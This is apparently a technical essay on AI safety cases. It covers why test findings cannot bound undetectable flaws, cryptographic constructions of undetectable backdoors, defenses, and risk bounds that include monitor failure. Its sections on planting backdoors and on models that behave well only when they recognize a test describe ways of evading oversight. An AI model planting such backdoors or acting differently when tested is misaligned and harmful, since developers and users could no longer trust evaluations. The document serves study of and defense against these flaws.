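# Bounding undetectable flaws in AI systems by arguments about training, internals and deployment

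## Why test findings cannot bound a flaw that no test can trigger

Before developers release a large AI model, testers give it many inputs, look for harmful behavior and report what they find. The developers fix what they can, then have to judge whether the flaws nobody found are few enough for the model to go into use. Several statistical methods can answer that question from the test record alone, and they work reasonably well for ordinary flaws. They do not work for flaws that no feasible test can trigger, because the test record would be the same whether the model had none of these flaws or a thousand.

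A flaw here means a model's disposition to cause serious harm under some condition, whether or not that condition ever occurs. The input or circumstance that activates the flaw is its trigger. A coding assistant that writes sound programs every day, but would insert a security hole on reading a certain phrase, has the flaw even if nobody ever types the phrase. A flaw's detection probability is the chance that a given testing effort reveals it, and a flaw is undetectable when that chance is zero or negligible for every test the evaluator can run. A planted flaw is one that someone put in deliberately, for example by adding doctored examples to the training data, and a planted flaw with a chosen trigger is called a backdoor. An emergent flaw is one that ordinary training produced without anyone intending it.

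Developers increasingly defend their judgment with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which uses a UK Ministry of Defence definition requiring a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a given application in a given operating environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, who should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. But safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering start from known failure modes and stable designs, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out, whereas a generative model's capabilities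 emerge unpredictably from training and its behavior varies with the prompt. Without a list of failure modes, much of the argument depends on test results. Developers may then rest the case on a finding-based bound, an upper limit on remaining flaws or failures that an analyst computes from what testers found or failed to find.

### What a clean test record supports

The simplest finding-based bound is the rule of three. Suppose testers run *n* independent tests, each with the same probability *p* of failure, and see no failures. The chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%, so we set (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the limit is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the limit is 0.1%. At that rate, a system that handles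 a million requests a day would fail a thousand times a day. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, as a reminder that a complication nobody has seen may still happen.

The rule limits the failure rate only on inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical trials, accordingly recommends asking two questions about any report of zero events, one of which is how thorough the methods of detection were. If a trial never measured liver function, the absence of liver damage among its 3,000 patients would be very weak evidence that the treatment is safe for the liver. Similarly, if a secret phrase makes a model misbehave, the probability of failure on an input with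 that phrase may be close to one, and 3,000 tests without the phrase have no bearing on it. The 0.1% limit remains correct for inputs like the tests.

A related bound covers the more usual case in which testers do find defects. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, treat each report from a software trial as a random draw from the population of users. If *s* of the *n* reports concern a defect that only one person reported, then *s*/*n* estimates the chance that the next user meets a defect nobody has reported yet. On average, this estimate is too high. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the mean estimate was 8.1% against a true value of 7.7%. In single runs of this simulation, the estimate reached or exceeded the true value only 57% of the time, so "upper bound" describes the average and not a high-confidence guarantee.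 A considerable advantage of the method is that it needs no assumption about how many defects there are or how the program is built.

Test findings can bound the damage from ordinary undiscovered defects because a defect that testers struggle to find is also one that ordinary users rarely meet. This doesn't hold for someone with a secret trigger, who can reach the defect at will. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas remark that a defect "reached by none is reported by no one" to explain why their count already reflects the structure of the software. With a backdoor, the same fact means that testers who lack the trigger have nothing to report, however much damage someone who holds it could do.

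### Two teams and the flaws that neither can find

Capture–recapture estimates the number of flaws rather than the rate of failure. Ecologists devised the method to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that researchers introduced the method to software inspection in 1992 to estimate how many faults inspectors had missed.

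Suppose two teams test the same model independently. Team A finds 40 flaws and Team B finds 30, with 20 in common, so Team B found half of Team A's flaws. If Team B is equally good at finding all the others, its 30 flaws are half of the total, which must be 60 (40 × 30 / 20). Together the teams found 50 different flaws (40 + 30 − 20), which leaves 10 unfound.

If the model had five more flaws, each triggered only by a long random string known only to the person who planted it, Team A would still find 40 flaws, Team B would still find 30, and the overlap would still be 20. The formula would still return 60, although the true total would be 65 and 15 flaws would be unfound. It would also return 60 if five thousand such flaws were added.

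The method fails here because it assumes that every flaw has some chance of being caught. Users of the method in other fields state this assumption openly. In *Female sex workers population size estimation in Rwanda*, Musengimana, Tuyishime and colleagues (2021) list among the assumptions of the two-round method that every member of the population has the same non-zero probability of encounter. Their field staff went to streets and venues three times in August 2018, handed out key holders and bracelets, and asked the women they met later whether they already had one. The estimate was 13,716, with a 95% credible range from 8,328 to 22,806. Women who worked from home and did not go to those places could not be counted, however many rounds the staff made, so Musengimana and colleagues call their total an underestimate. The third round let them drop the assumption that all the women were equally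 easy to meet, but they still had to assume that staff could meet every woman. The model in *Estimating Animal Abundance in Ground Beef Batches Assayed with Molecular Markers* also allows capture probabilities to differ between animals but requires them all to be above zero.

A more refined statistical model cannot fix this problem, as Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*. They split the likelihood, which measures how well a candidate answer fits the data, into two factors. One factor concerns the pattern of overlaps among the items that somebody found. The other concerns how many items everybody missed, and it depends on the probability of escaping every search. Analysts can estimate that probability from the overlaps only by assuming a link between the two, and no data can test that assumption.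 Models with different assumptions can fit the observed overlaps identically and still give arbitrarily different totals. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise producing no estimate when nobody can justify an assumption from knowledge of the subject.

Suppose the model contains *R* flaws that the teams could find and *M* that they could not. The overlaps between the teams' findings depend only on *R* and on how easy each of those flaws is to find. Every value of *M* therefore fits the data equally well, and adding more teams would not change that.

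Even with ordinary faults, capture-recapture tends to underestimate how many remain, which is the unsafe direction for an error. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute the low estimates to software development not fully meeting the method's assumptions, and propose a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the underestimation was substantial. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the method to language models. Its first assumption is that the sampling reaches the whole universe of interest, and it describes its count of distinct items as a lower bound, whereas a safety case needs an upper bound.

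### Three reasons why a flaw never shows itself

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a general form for a hidden conditional flaw. The system behaves maliciously when *T*(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*) = 1 and normally when *T* = 0. Here *x* is the current input, *e* is the surroundings, such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions, *m* is the stored memory, and *h* is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and permissions. Testing misses the flaw when *T* = 0 in every test. This can happen for three reasons, which call for different responses.

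The trigger may be secret. If it is a random string of 128 bits, a billion guesses (about 2^30) have a chance of about 2^−98, or roughly 3 in 10^30, of finding it. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes, for lay readers, a cleverer design that uses a digital signature as the trigger. Each input needs a different signature, which only the holder of a key can produce. Cryptographers have proved that no test of inputs and outputs alone exposes such a backdoor. Secret triggers are mainly a concern with planted flaws. Ordinary training might also leave a model that reacts badly to some odd string, but nobody would know the string, so it would have to turn up by accident.

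A tester may be unable to stage the condition that triggers a flaw, even if they know exactly what it is. The model might misbehave after a certain date, once it has real authority over a company's payments, or in response to a world event that has not happened yet. Matsuoka lists dates, signs of deployment, particular tools or permission sets, and states that build up over several turns of conversation among the demonstrated and plausible triggers. He concludes that tests of a model in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside a different harness. In his notation, such tests vary *x* and leave *e*, *m* and *h* mostly unchanged. A tester can set a false clock or give the model fake credentials, and this works if the model responds to the imitation as it would to the real thing, but nobody can imitate an event whose details are still unknown.

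Finally, the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Test scenarios often contain signs such as invented company names or problems much tidier than real work. If good behavior depends on such signs, the flaw is triggered by their absence, which is common in real use. The flaw might then appear on the first day of use, after thousands of clean tests whose inputs seemed to a human reader just like those of real users. No attacker is necessary, since training could in principle produce such a disposition unintentionally. Better testing can help most in this case, because a test that the model cannot tell from real use restores the chance of detection. But it is hard to know whether a test meets that standard, because a clean result is equally consistent with a well-behaved model and with one that recognized the test.

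### Zero and merely small

None of this applies to flaws that are only hard to find. If a single test reveals a flaw with probability *q*, then *n* independent tests reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a flaw that shows itself once in 10,000 tests, 3,000 tests give a 26% chance of catching it and 30,000 tests give 95%. More testing is expensive here, but it makes detection more likely, so a bound based on test findings is the right tool. A 95% chance of finding the 128-bit string would take about 10^39 random guesses, or some 3 × 10^22 years at a billion guesses a second. The detection probability is above zero, but too small to be useful in practice.

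Whether a flaw is undetectable depends partly on the evaluator. A team that tests only in English cannot detect a flaw that only Welsh prompts trigger, but could easily find it by also testing in Welsh. Access to the model's weights, or a better method of searching for triggers, can make other flaws detectable. Any claim that a flaw is undetectable should therefore specify who is testing and by what means, and a safety case that cites a bound from testing should make clear which flaws those means could have found.

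Evidence about the remaining flaws has to come from something other than test findings. Feakins and colleagues take a similar position on safety cases for frontier AI in general, which they say present a system as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it at deployment. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that birdstrike tests are one step among many. There are four other grounds to consider for undetectable flaws. None of them yields a count of flaws, so a bound based on them has to take another form, such as a probability that a flaw of a stated kind is absent. Records and controls on how a model was made can limit who had the opportunity to plant a flaw in it. Knowledge of the training data and method can support arguments about which flaws training could have produced. The model's internals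 can be inspected for the mechanism of a flaw without needing its trigger. Monitoring in use is meant to limit how much harm follows before someone steps in, if the trigger does arrive.

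## What has been proved about backdoors that cannot be detected

Mathematical proofs show that testing will not expose some backdoors. These proofs usually show that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also solve a problem that modern cryptography relies on and that experts believe no feasible computation can solve. Each proof covers certain kinds of model, assumes that the attacker controls a particular part of training, and limits what the inspector can examine or compute. These conditions determine whether the proof applies to the model in a given safety case.

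### Three senses of undetectable

The definitions come from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which uses the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. An honest firm runs the agreed training algorithm, but a dishonest one could run a different algorithm that produces both a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the firm can reverse the decision on any application by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so it could sell approvals. The backdoor is undetectable if the bank cannot tell which of the two algorithms produced its classifier.

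A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored model from one without the backdoor using only inputs and outputs, even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It cannot distinguish the models if its advantage over guessing is negligible, which means that the advantage shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of that size.

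Under white-box undetectability, the inspector has the same limit on computing power but is given the complete model, including its architecture and every weight. White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, since anyone with the complete model can run it.

Statistical undetectability must hold even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, define it by the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two training processes give to any one event. If the bank is equally likely to receive either kind of model and the distance is ε, no method of inspection can identify which kind it received with probability above 1/2 + ε/2, so a distance of 0.01 allows at most 50.5%. Bogdanov and colleagues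 require this distance to shrink toward zero as the models grow, which is looser than the cryptographic requirement that the inspector's advantage become negligible.

All three definitions concern telling two training processes apart, which is different from finding a trigger. A bank might notice a suspicious mechanism in its classifier but be unable to find an input that activates it. It might also find harmful inputs easily but be unable to tell whether anyone planted them. Both cases occur among the constructions below.

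### A signature check inside any classifier

The most general construction uses the digital signatures mentioned earlier, which only the holder of the private key can produce but anyone can check with the public key. The trainer adds a routine that treats part of each input as a possible signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the classifier's output. Otherwise, it leaves the output unchanged.

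Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this backdoor is black-box undetectable in any classifier. They assume only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, a minimal assumption in cryptography. The trainer must be able to alter the finished model but does not need the training data. Even someone who reads the whole backdoored model cannot efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. Someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one, a property the 2022 paper calls non-replicability. An investigator therefore could not use a log of past attacks to work out the inputs for the next one.

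Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, moves them in whatever direction reduces the error. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves it unchanged, whatever measure of error the client chooses. The rewritten network has one more layer and is larger by a constant factor.

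This construction is weak because it does not hide the checking routine from someone who reads the weights. The routine can be small, since some signature schemes fit into a network only four layers deep, but someone inspecting the internals can still look for it.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, remove this weakness by assuming that honest developers also apply indistinguishability obfuscation to their models before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. This procedure rewrites a program so that no efficient observer can tell which of two programs with the same behavior it started from. If one-way functions and efficient obfuscation of this kind exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable in a model produced by any training method followed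 by obfuscation. Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text, to extend the idea to language models, on the further assumption that a suitable steganographic function is available.

Bogdanov and colleagues object that these constructions are far from practical and that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. The theorem does not cover a model released with ordinary weights, and a cautious buyer could refuse an obfuscated one. Bogdanov and colleagues also cite *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), by Draguns and colleagues, which concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. As far as they know, that work is empirical and does not prove that its backdoors are undetectable.

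### Tampering only with the random numbers

Training a neural network uses random numbers, at least to set its initial weights. Someone who controls only these numbers can sometimes plant a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer. The method draws the hidden layer's weights from a normal distribution and never changes them. The layer computes weighted sums of the inputs and applies a cosine to them. The method learns only how to combine the resulting features into a decision.

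The dishonest trainer follows this method on the prescribed data but replaces the random numbers with ones that look normally distributed but contain a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction. Adding the secret to an input flips the sign of every feature and so reverses the decision. No efficient inspector can detect the change, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the same kind of problem. A second version covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and assumes instead that it is hard to find a hidden sparse pattern in noisy data.

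The client could therefore receive a backdoored model even with a cryptographic proof that the firm ran exactly the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, unless someone also secured the randomness.

This backdoor is less of a practical threat than the theorem suggests. Anyone who sees an input before and after triggering can subtract one from the other and recover the key. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, cited by Bogdanov and colleagues, also observed that someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause an error) than the backdoor provides. So although the planting is undetectable, a tester could find comparable failures by ordinary adversarial search, and the classifier's weakness counts as a findable flaw, whoever caused it. In practice, training also changes a network's initial weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open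 whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can survive that.

### Deep networks and inspectors with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the attack on training randomness to deep networks, and prove that the trainer's key lets its holder do something outsiders cannot. The key holder can add a secret pattern to any input with almost no effect on the model's output, even though the changed input ought to produce a noticeably different output. In a sensitive system, this could cause false negatives or false positives. The key holder has less control than in the loan example, where they could choose the decision.

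The theorem covers networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a matrix of random normal numbers that compresses *n* input values into a much smaller number *m*, and training leaves it frozen.
- The remaining layers together are bi-Lipschitz. Small changes in their input cannot cause very large changes in their output, and large changes in their input cannot nearly vanish.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, as pixel values are.

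Because the first layer compresses so heavily, it almost cancels many patterns of +1 and −1. Finding one for a given matrix is a hard lattice problem, so the trainer chooses the pattern first and then draws a matrix that nearly cancels it. If the matrix is *A* and the pattern is *z*, then *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az*, which is almost equal to *Ax*, and the later layers turn these two nearly equal signals into nearly equal outputs. An outsider who finds such a pair of inputs must have found a near-cancellation in the first layer, and so have solved the lattice problem, because the second constraint prevents the later layers from erasing a large difference. The data and the training procedure are the same as in honest training, and only the random numbers in the first layer differ.

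The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is of order √(*m*/*n*), up to logarithmic factors. With a million inputs compressed to a hundred values, √(*m*/*n*) is 0.01. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that a simple test, adding up the squares of the matrix's entries, achieves an advantage of this order. The sum is slightly lower than expected for a planted matrix because the matrix has almost no component along the secret pattern. No other test does better by more than a logarithmic factor, however much computing power the inspector has.

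They measure a backdoor's strength as the smallest gap between two outputs that an efficient outsider can produce, divided by the largest gap that the key holder ever gets. Any ratio above one gives the key holder an advantage. The guaranteed ratio grows exponentially in *n*/*m*, roughly as 2^(*n*/*m*) divided by factors for the size and depth of the network. The depth factor can be large. The theorem for deep networks assumes leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative signals instead of setting them to zero. With the common setting that shrinks them a hundredfold, ten layers reduce the guarantee by a factor of 10^20, or about 2^66. The input would then have to be more than 66 times as large as the first layer's output for the theorem to guarantee any advantage.

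The limit on outsiders rests on the lattice assumption and applies only to efficient ones. An inspector with unlimited time could find a suitable pattern by trying them all, but would learn little from it, since honestly trained networks of this kind contain such patterns too. In a backdoored network, the trainer already knows one, but the weights carry almost no trace of that knowledge. A claim that such a backdoor is absent would therefore have to rest on evidence about who could have chosen the random numbers.

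Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing. Their network compresses each picture's 784 pixel values to 256 and produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture. They chose an embedding over a classifier because a classifier's last layer would have to compress again, which the second constraint forbids. A simple classifier placed on top of the embedding reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Its accuracy fell to 86.5% after they made the pictures grayer to leave room for the secret pattern.

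At this size the theorem gives little assurance, since √(256/784) is about 0.57 and 2^(784/256) is only about 8. In separate tests on single matrices with 100 inputs, the planted pattern left a remainder hundreds of millions of times smaller than the smallest that three search algorithms found. This cancellation is far stronger than the theorem guarantees, and Bogdanov and colleagues explain that a pattern that cancels so closely is no longer statistically undetectable. They think it plausible that efficient inspectors would still miss it, but they have not proved this.

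Bogdanov and colleagues describe two further papers from 2026, by Choudhary and colleagues and by Eggen and colleagues, on planting backdoors in more realistic models, specifically modern image classifiers. The evidence that these backdoors are undetectable is computational or empirical, not statistical.

### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognize the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025). The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker produces a backdoored function that differs from the original on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. With equal probability, the defender receives either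 the original function and a random input, or the backdoored function and the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and must say which pair it received.

Without limits on computation, the outcome depends on ε and on the VC dimension *d* of the class of functions the attacker chooses from. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of yes and no. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15*d*ε or one half, whichever is greater. For *d* = 1,000, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time if the backdoor affects one input in a million, but the guarantee falls to 50% if it affects one in ten thousand.

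The defender wins by training many replacements for the suspect function, each on a small, fresh sample of inputs labeled by that function. Each replacement predicts the answer for the input in question, and the defender flags the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer. A small sample will usually miss the few altered inputs, so a replacement tends to behave like the original function. A class is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm can learn any function in it from examples. For such classes, this defense takes a feasible amount of computing, so they are all efficiently defendable.

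Defense can also be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. For trees of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, a defender can detect a backdoor just by checking how many questions the tree asked. A change that affects very few inputs has to be at the end of a very long series of questions, which ordinary inputs rarely need.

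If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, backdoors can be undetectable in general polynomial-size circuits, a class broad enough to contain obfuscated programs. An attacker can change a circuit's answer on a single input so that no efficient defender detects the change noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger.

Neither result settles whether backdoors in large neural networks can be detected. Networks can represent obfuscated circuits, but Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in the looser sense of being very hard to understand.

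The positive results assume a random trigger, which limits how far they apply to emergent flaws. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could make the original and backdoored functions mirror images of each other, and no defense would work. Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of training and uncooperatively when those signs are missing. That trigger depends on the model's architecture and training data rather than being drawn at random, so a replacement learned in a similar way might have the same flaw. They therefore see more promise in defenses that examine how a model computes its answer, like the check on decision trees.

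### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may also be able to neutralize a backdoor without knowing whether there is one, for example by randomized smoothing. This runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. The lecture notes *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, Alam and Saalmann, 2026) give the guarantee for normally distributed noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer appears with probability *p*, the smoothed answer stays the same for every input within a distance *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is about 0.64. A trigger that moves the input by less than *R* has no effect. But an attacker can design a trigger that moves it further, or corrupt the model's answers throughout the region around a chosen input.

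Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this problem by querying the model far from the suspect input. Their method requires the correct answers to follow a known kind of mathematical structure. The lecture notes illustrate the principle with polynomials over a finite field, where arithmetic wraps around as on a clock. Suppose the correct answer is a polynomial of degree 4 and the model is wrong on at most one input in 15. To answer a query, the defender draws a random line through it and asks the model about five other points on the line. Each point on its own is uniformly random, so the chance that any of the five answers is wrong is at most 5 × 1/15, or one third. If all five are correct, they determine the polynomial along the line, which gives the answer to the original query. Repeating this with new lines and taking the most common result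 makes an error very unlikely. The method works even if the attacker has corrupted the query and everything near it, because the defender never asks the model about those inputs.

The guarantees are weaker for real numbers. When the correct answers are close to a linear function of *n* variables, the 2024 method needs no clean data, and the number of queries does not grow with *n*. But it guarantees an answer within δ of the correct one only if the model is already accurate to δ/(20*n*) on most inputs. With 1,000 variables, the model's error on those inputs must be 20,000 times smaller than δ. The attacker can still steer the answer within that margin of δ. If the noise in the true labels is benign, an improved method removes systematic bias and makes the loss of accuracy grow more slowly with *n*. For polynomials, the loss grows rapidly with the degree.

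The defender can also recover an entire clean model when the task is to learn a yes-or-no function, such as a shallow decision tree, that has a few dominant components and takes uniformly random inputs. Any accurate model must share the function's dominant components, whatever else an attacker has added. The defender identifies these components by querying the model, then estimates their sizes from clean data.

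These proofs hold even if the model has a backdoor. The model only has to be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a modest random sample. The proofs also assume that the task's true answers have the required structure and that its inputs follow a known distribution. Where this holds, a developer could limit the harm from a backdoor without learning whether the model had one. Nobody has identified such a structure for language models, and Vafa and colleagues list as an open question whether natural language has any useful version of it.

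### What control of each channel allows

The constructions show what a trainer who controls part of the process could do on purpose. They do not show that ordinary training produces anything similar, so they give no estimate of how common undetectable emergent flaws are. The proofs are also mostly asymptotic. They describe what happens as models grow but do not establish how many hours of inspection would suffice for a particular model.

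The strongest results do not cover today's language models as they are usually built. Training normally adjusts the first layer along with the rest, which breaks the first constraint of the statistical theorem, and developers do not put the models through indistinguishability obfuscation. The signature construction applies more widely, but its proof does not show that the checking routine stays hidden from someone who reads the weights. A backdoor that no theorem covers may still be undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suspected that their method for random features would extend to other networks, and the statistical result has since extended the attack on training randomness to deeper networks.

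The table sorts the constructions by installation channel, the route by which a flaw enters a model. The defenses make no assumption about how the attacker changed the model, so they do not depend on the channel.

| Channel the attacker controls | Result | Models covered | Who cannot detect the backdoor | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct editing of the weights | Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), signatures | Any classifier | Efficient testers with black-box access | One-way functions |
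| Direct editing of the weights, before an obfuscated release | Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks from any training method, if honest developers obfuscate too | Efficient inspectors with white-box access | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
| Training randomness | Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), random features | Networks with one hidden layer of random features | Efficient inspectors with white-box access | Hard lattice problems, or hard sparse-pattern problems for the ReLU version |
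| Training randomness, first layer only | Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | Any inspector, apart from an advantage of order √(*m*/*n*) | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems to stop outsiders from matching the key holder |
| Training code | No separate theorem | As above, if the code supplies the random numbers or writes the final weights | As above | As above |
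| Data and labels | No construction here; another theorem shows that poisoned labels cannot carry cryptographic hardness | – | – | – |

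## What a bound looks like when it does not rest on test findings

A developer who cannot count hidden flaws can still ask how likely one is to cause harm. Three things have to happen: the model has the flaw, something triggers it, and no safeguard stops the behavior before it does serious damage. For one stated kind of flaw and a stated period of use, the chance of harm is therefore

P(harm) = P(flaw present) × P(triggered, given present) × P(not stopped, given triggered).

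This holds without assuming that the three events are independent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. If a developer can defend an upper limit for each factor, the product of the limits is an upper limit on the chance of harm. Each kind of flaw needs its own product, and the sum of the products is a limit for all of them together. One minus the first factor is the probability of absence, which is the confidence that a flaw of the stated kind is not there, argued from evidence other than test findings.

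Here is an example with invented numbers. A company thinks there is a 2% chance that someone planted a backdoor in its coding assistant. If the backdoor exists, the company estimates a 10% chance that someone will use the trigger in the next year and, if they do, a 20% chance that its monitoring will fail to prevent the harm. The chance of harm over the year is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

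The company may have chosen 20% because its monitor caught four out of five staged attacks. But if one insider controls both the training data and the monitor, that person can plant the backdoor and disable the monitor. The third factor is then 1, and the chance of harm rises to 0.02 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.002. If the insider also intends to use the trigger, the second factor approaches 1 and the chance of harm approaches 0.02. Even if this insider accounts for only half of the 2%, and the second factor stays at 10%, the total is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.0012, three times the original figure. The company therefore needs to use the monitor's performance in the cases where the flaw exists, rather than its average performance, because those may be the cases where someone has tampered with the monitor.

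The second factor depends heavily on the kind of trigger. If the trigger is a secret string, the factor is the chance that someone who knows the string decides to use it. If the trigger is a calendar date, the factor is 1 for any model still in use on that date. The factor is also close to 1 if the model misbehaves whenever it sees no signs of a test.

### How clean tests change the first factor

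Bayes' rule shows how much a clean test record should change the estimate of P(flaw present). Let *p* be the estimate before testing and *d* the chance that the whole testing effort would reveal the flaw if it were there. Without the flaw, the tests are certain to come out clean (ignoring false alarms). With it, they come out clean with probability 1 − *d*. The estimate after clean tests is therefore

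P(flaw present, given clean tests) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If *p* is 2% and *d* is one half, the result is 0.01/0.99, or about 1%. If *d* is zero, the result stays at 2%.

*On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) derives a version of this formula for a series of independent tests of ordinary software. In one example, a program has a 10% chance of being free of faults, and if it does have faults, each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing them. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance that the program is fault-free is still around 10%.

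They also warn against reading a statistical confidence level as a probability. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 programs are perfect, and a faulty program has a 5% chance of passing the tests. All 200 perfect programs pass, as do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. The classical calculation gives "95% confidence" that a program which passed is perfect, but the actual probability is 200/690, or 29%. It is this low because only 2% of the programs were perfect to begin with, and the tests cannot supply that figure. If the tests have no chance of detecting a flaw, a safety case depends entirely on an estimate of that starting share.

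### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft engineers faced a milder version of this problem. Testing could in principle reveal the faults, but it would have taken far too long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that must have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this requirement would run for about 10^10 hours on average before failing, which is over a million years. With ten computers running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be about 114,000 years.

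Fixing bugs along the way does not shorten the testing enough. In one program, removing six bugs cut the failure probability per input from 0.98 to below 0.001. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that the last one alone would take 340,000 years to appear. They make an exception for a system that receives one input a day, which could pass the necessary tests in 16 months if each took a tenth of a second. Some uses of AI may also qualify, since a developer can run many copies of a model at once.

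Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayes' rule. For an observer with no prior knowledge, software that has run for *t* hours without failure has a 50% chance of surviving another *t* hours. Showing a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without failure. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours, but wants to claim a 50% chance of surviving a million, must practically believe the claim before testing starts. So most of the support for a claim of very high reliability must come from evidence other than testing.

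### The probability that software has no faults

One response was to estimate the chance that the software has no dangerous faults, instead of how often it fails. *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) introduces this approach formally, and *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) develops it. Strigini and Povyakalo count only faults that would violate a safety requirement, so a program with harmless errors can still qualify as fault-free.

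Fault-free software never fails, so if the probability that a system is fault-free is *P*, its chance of handling any number of demands (occasions on which it has to act) without failure is at least *P*. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will survive them all, an assessor could show that it fails at most about once in 100,000 demands. A 90% probability that the system is fault-free gives at least the same assurance, and would still do so for a billion demands.

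*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives a formula for the chance that software survives *n* demands without failing. If the software is fault-free with probability *P*, and faulty software fails on each demand with probability *q*, that chance is *P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*n*. Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows.

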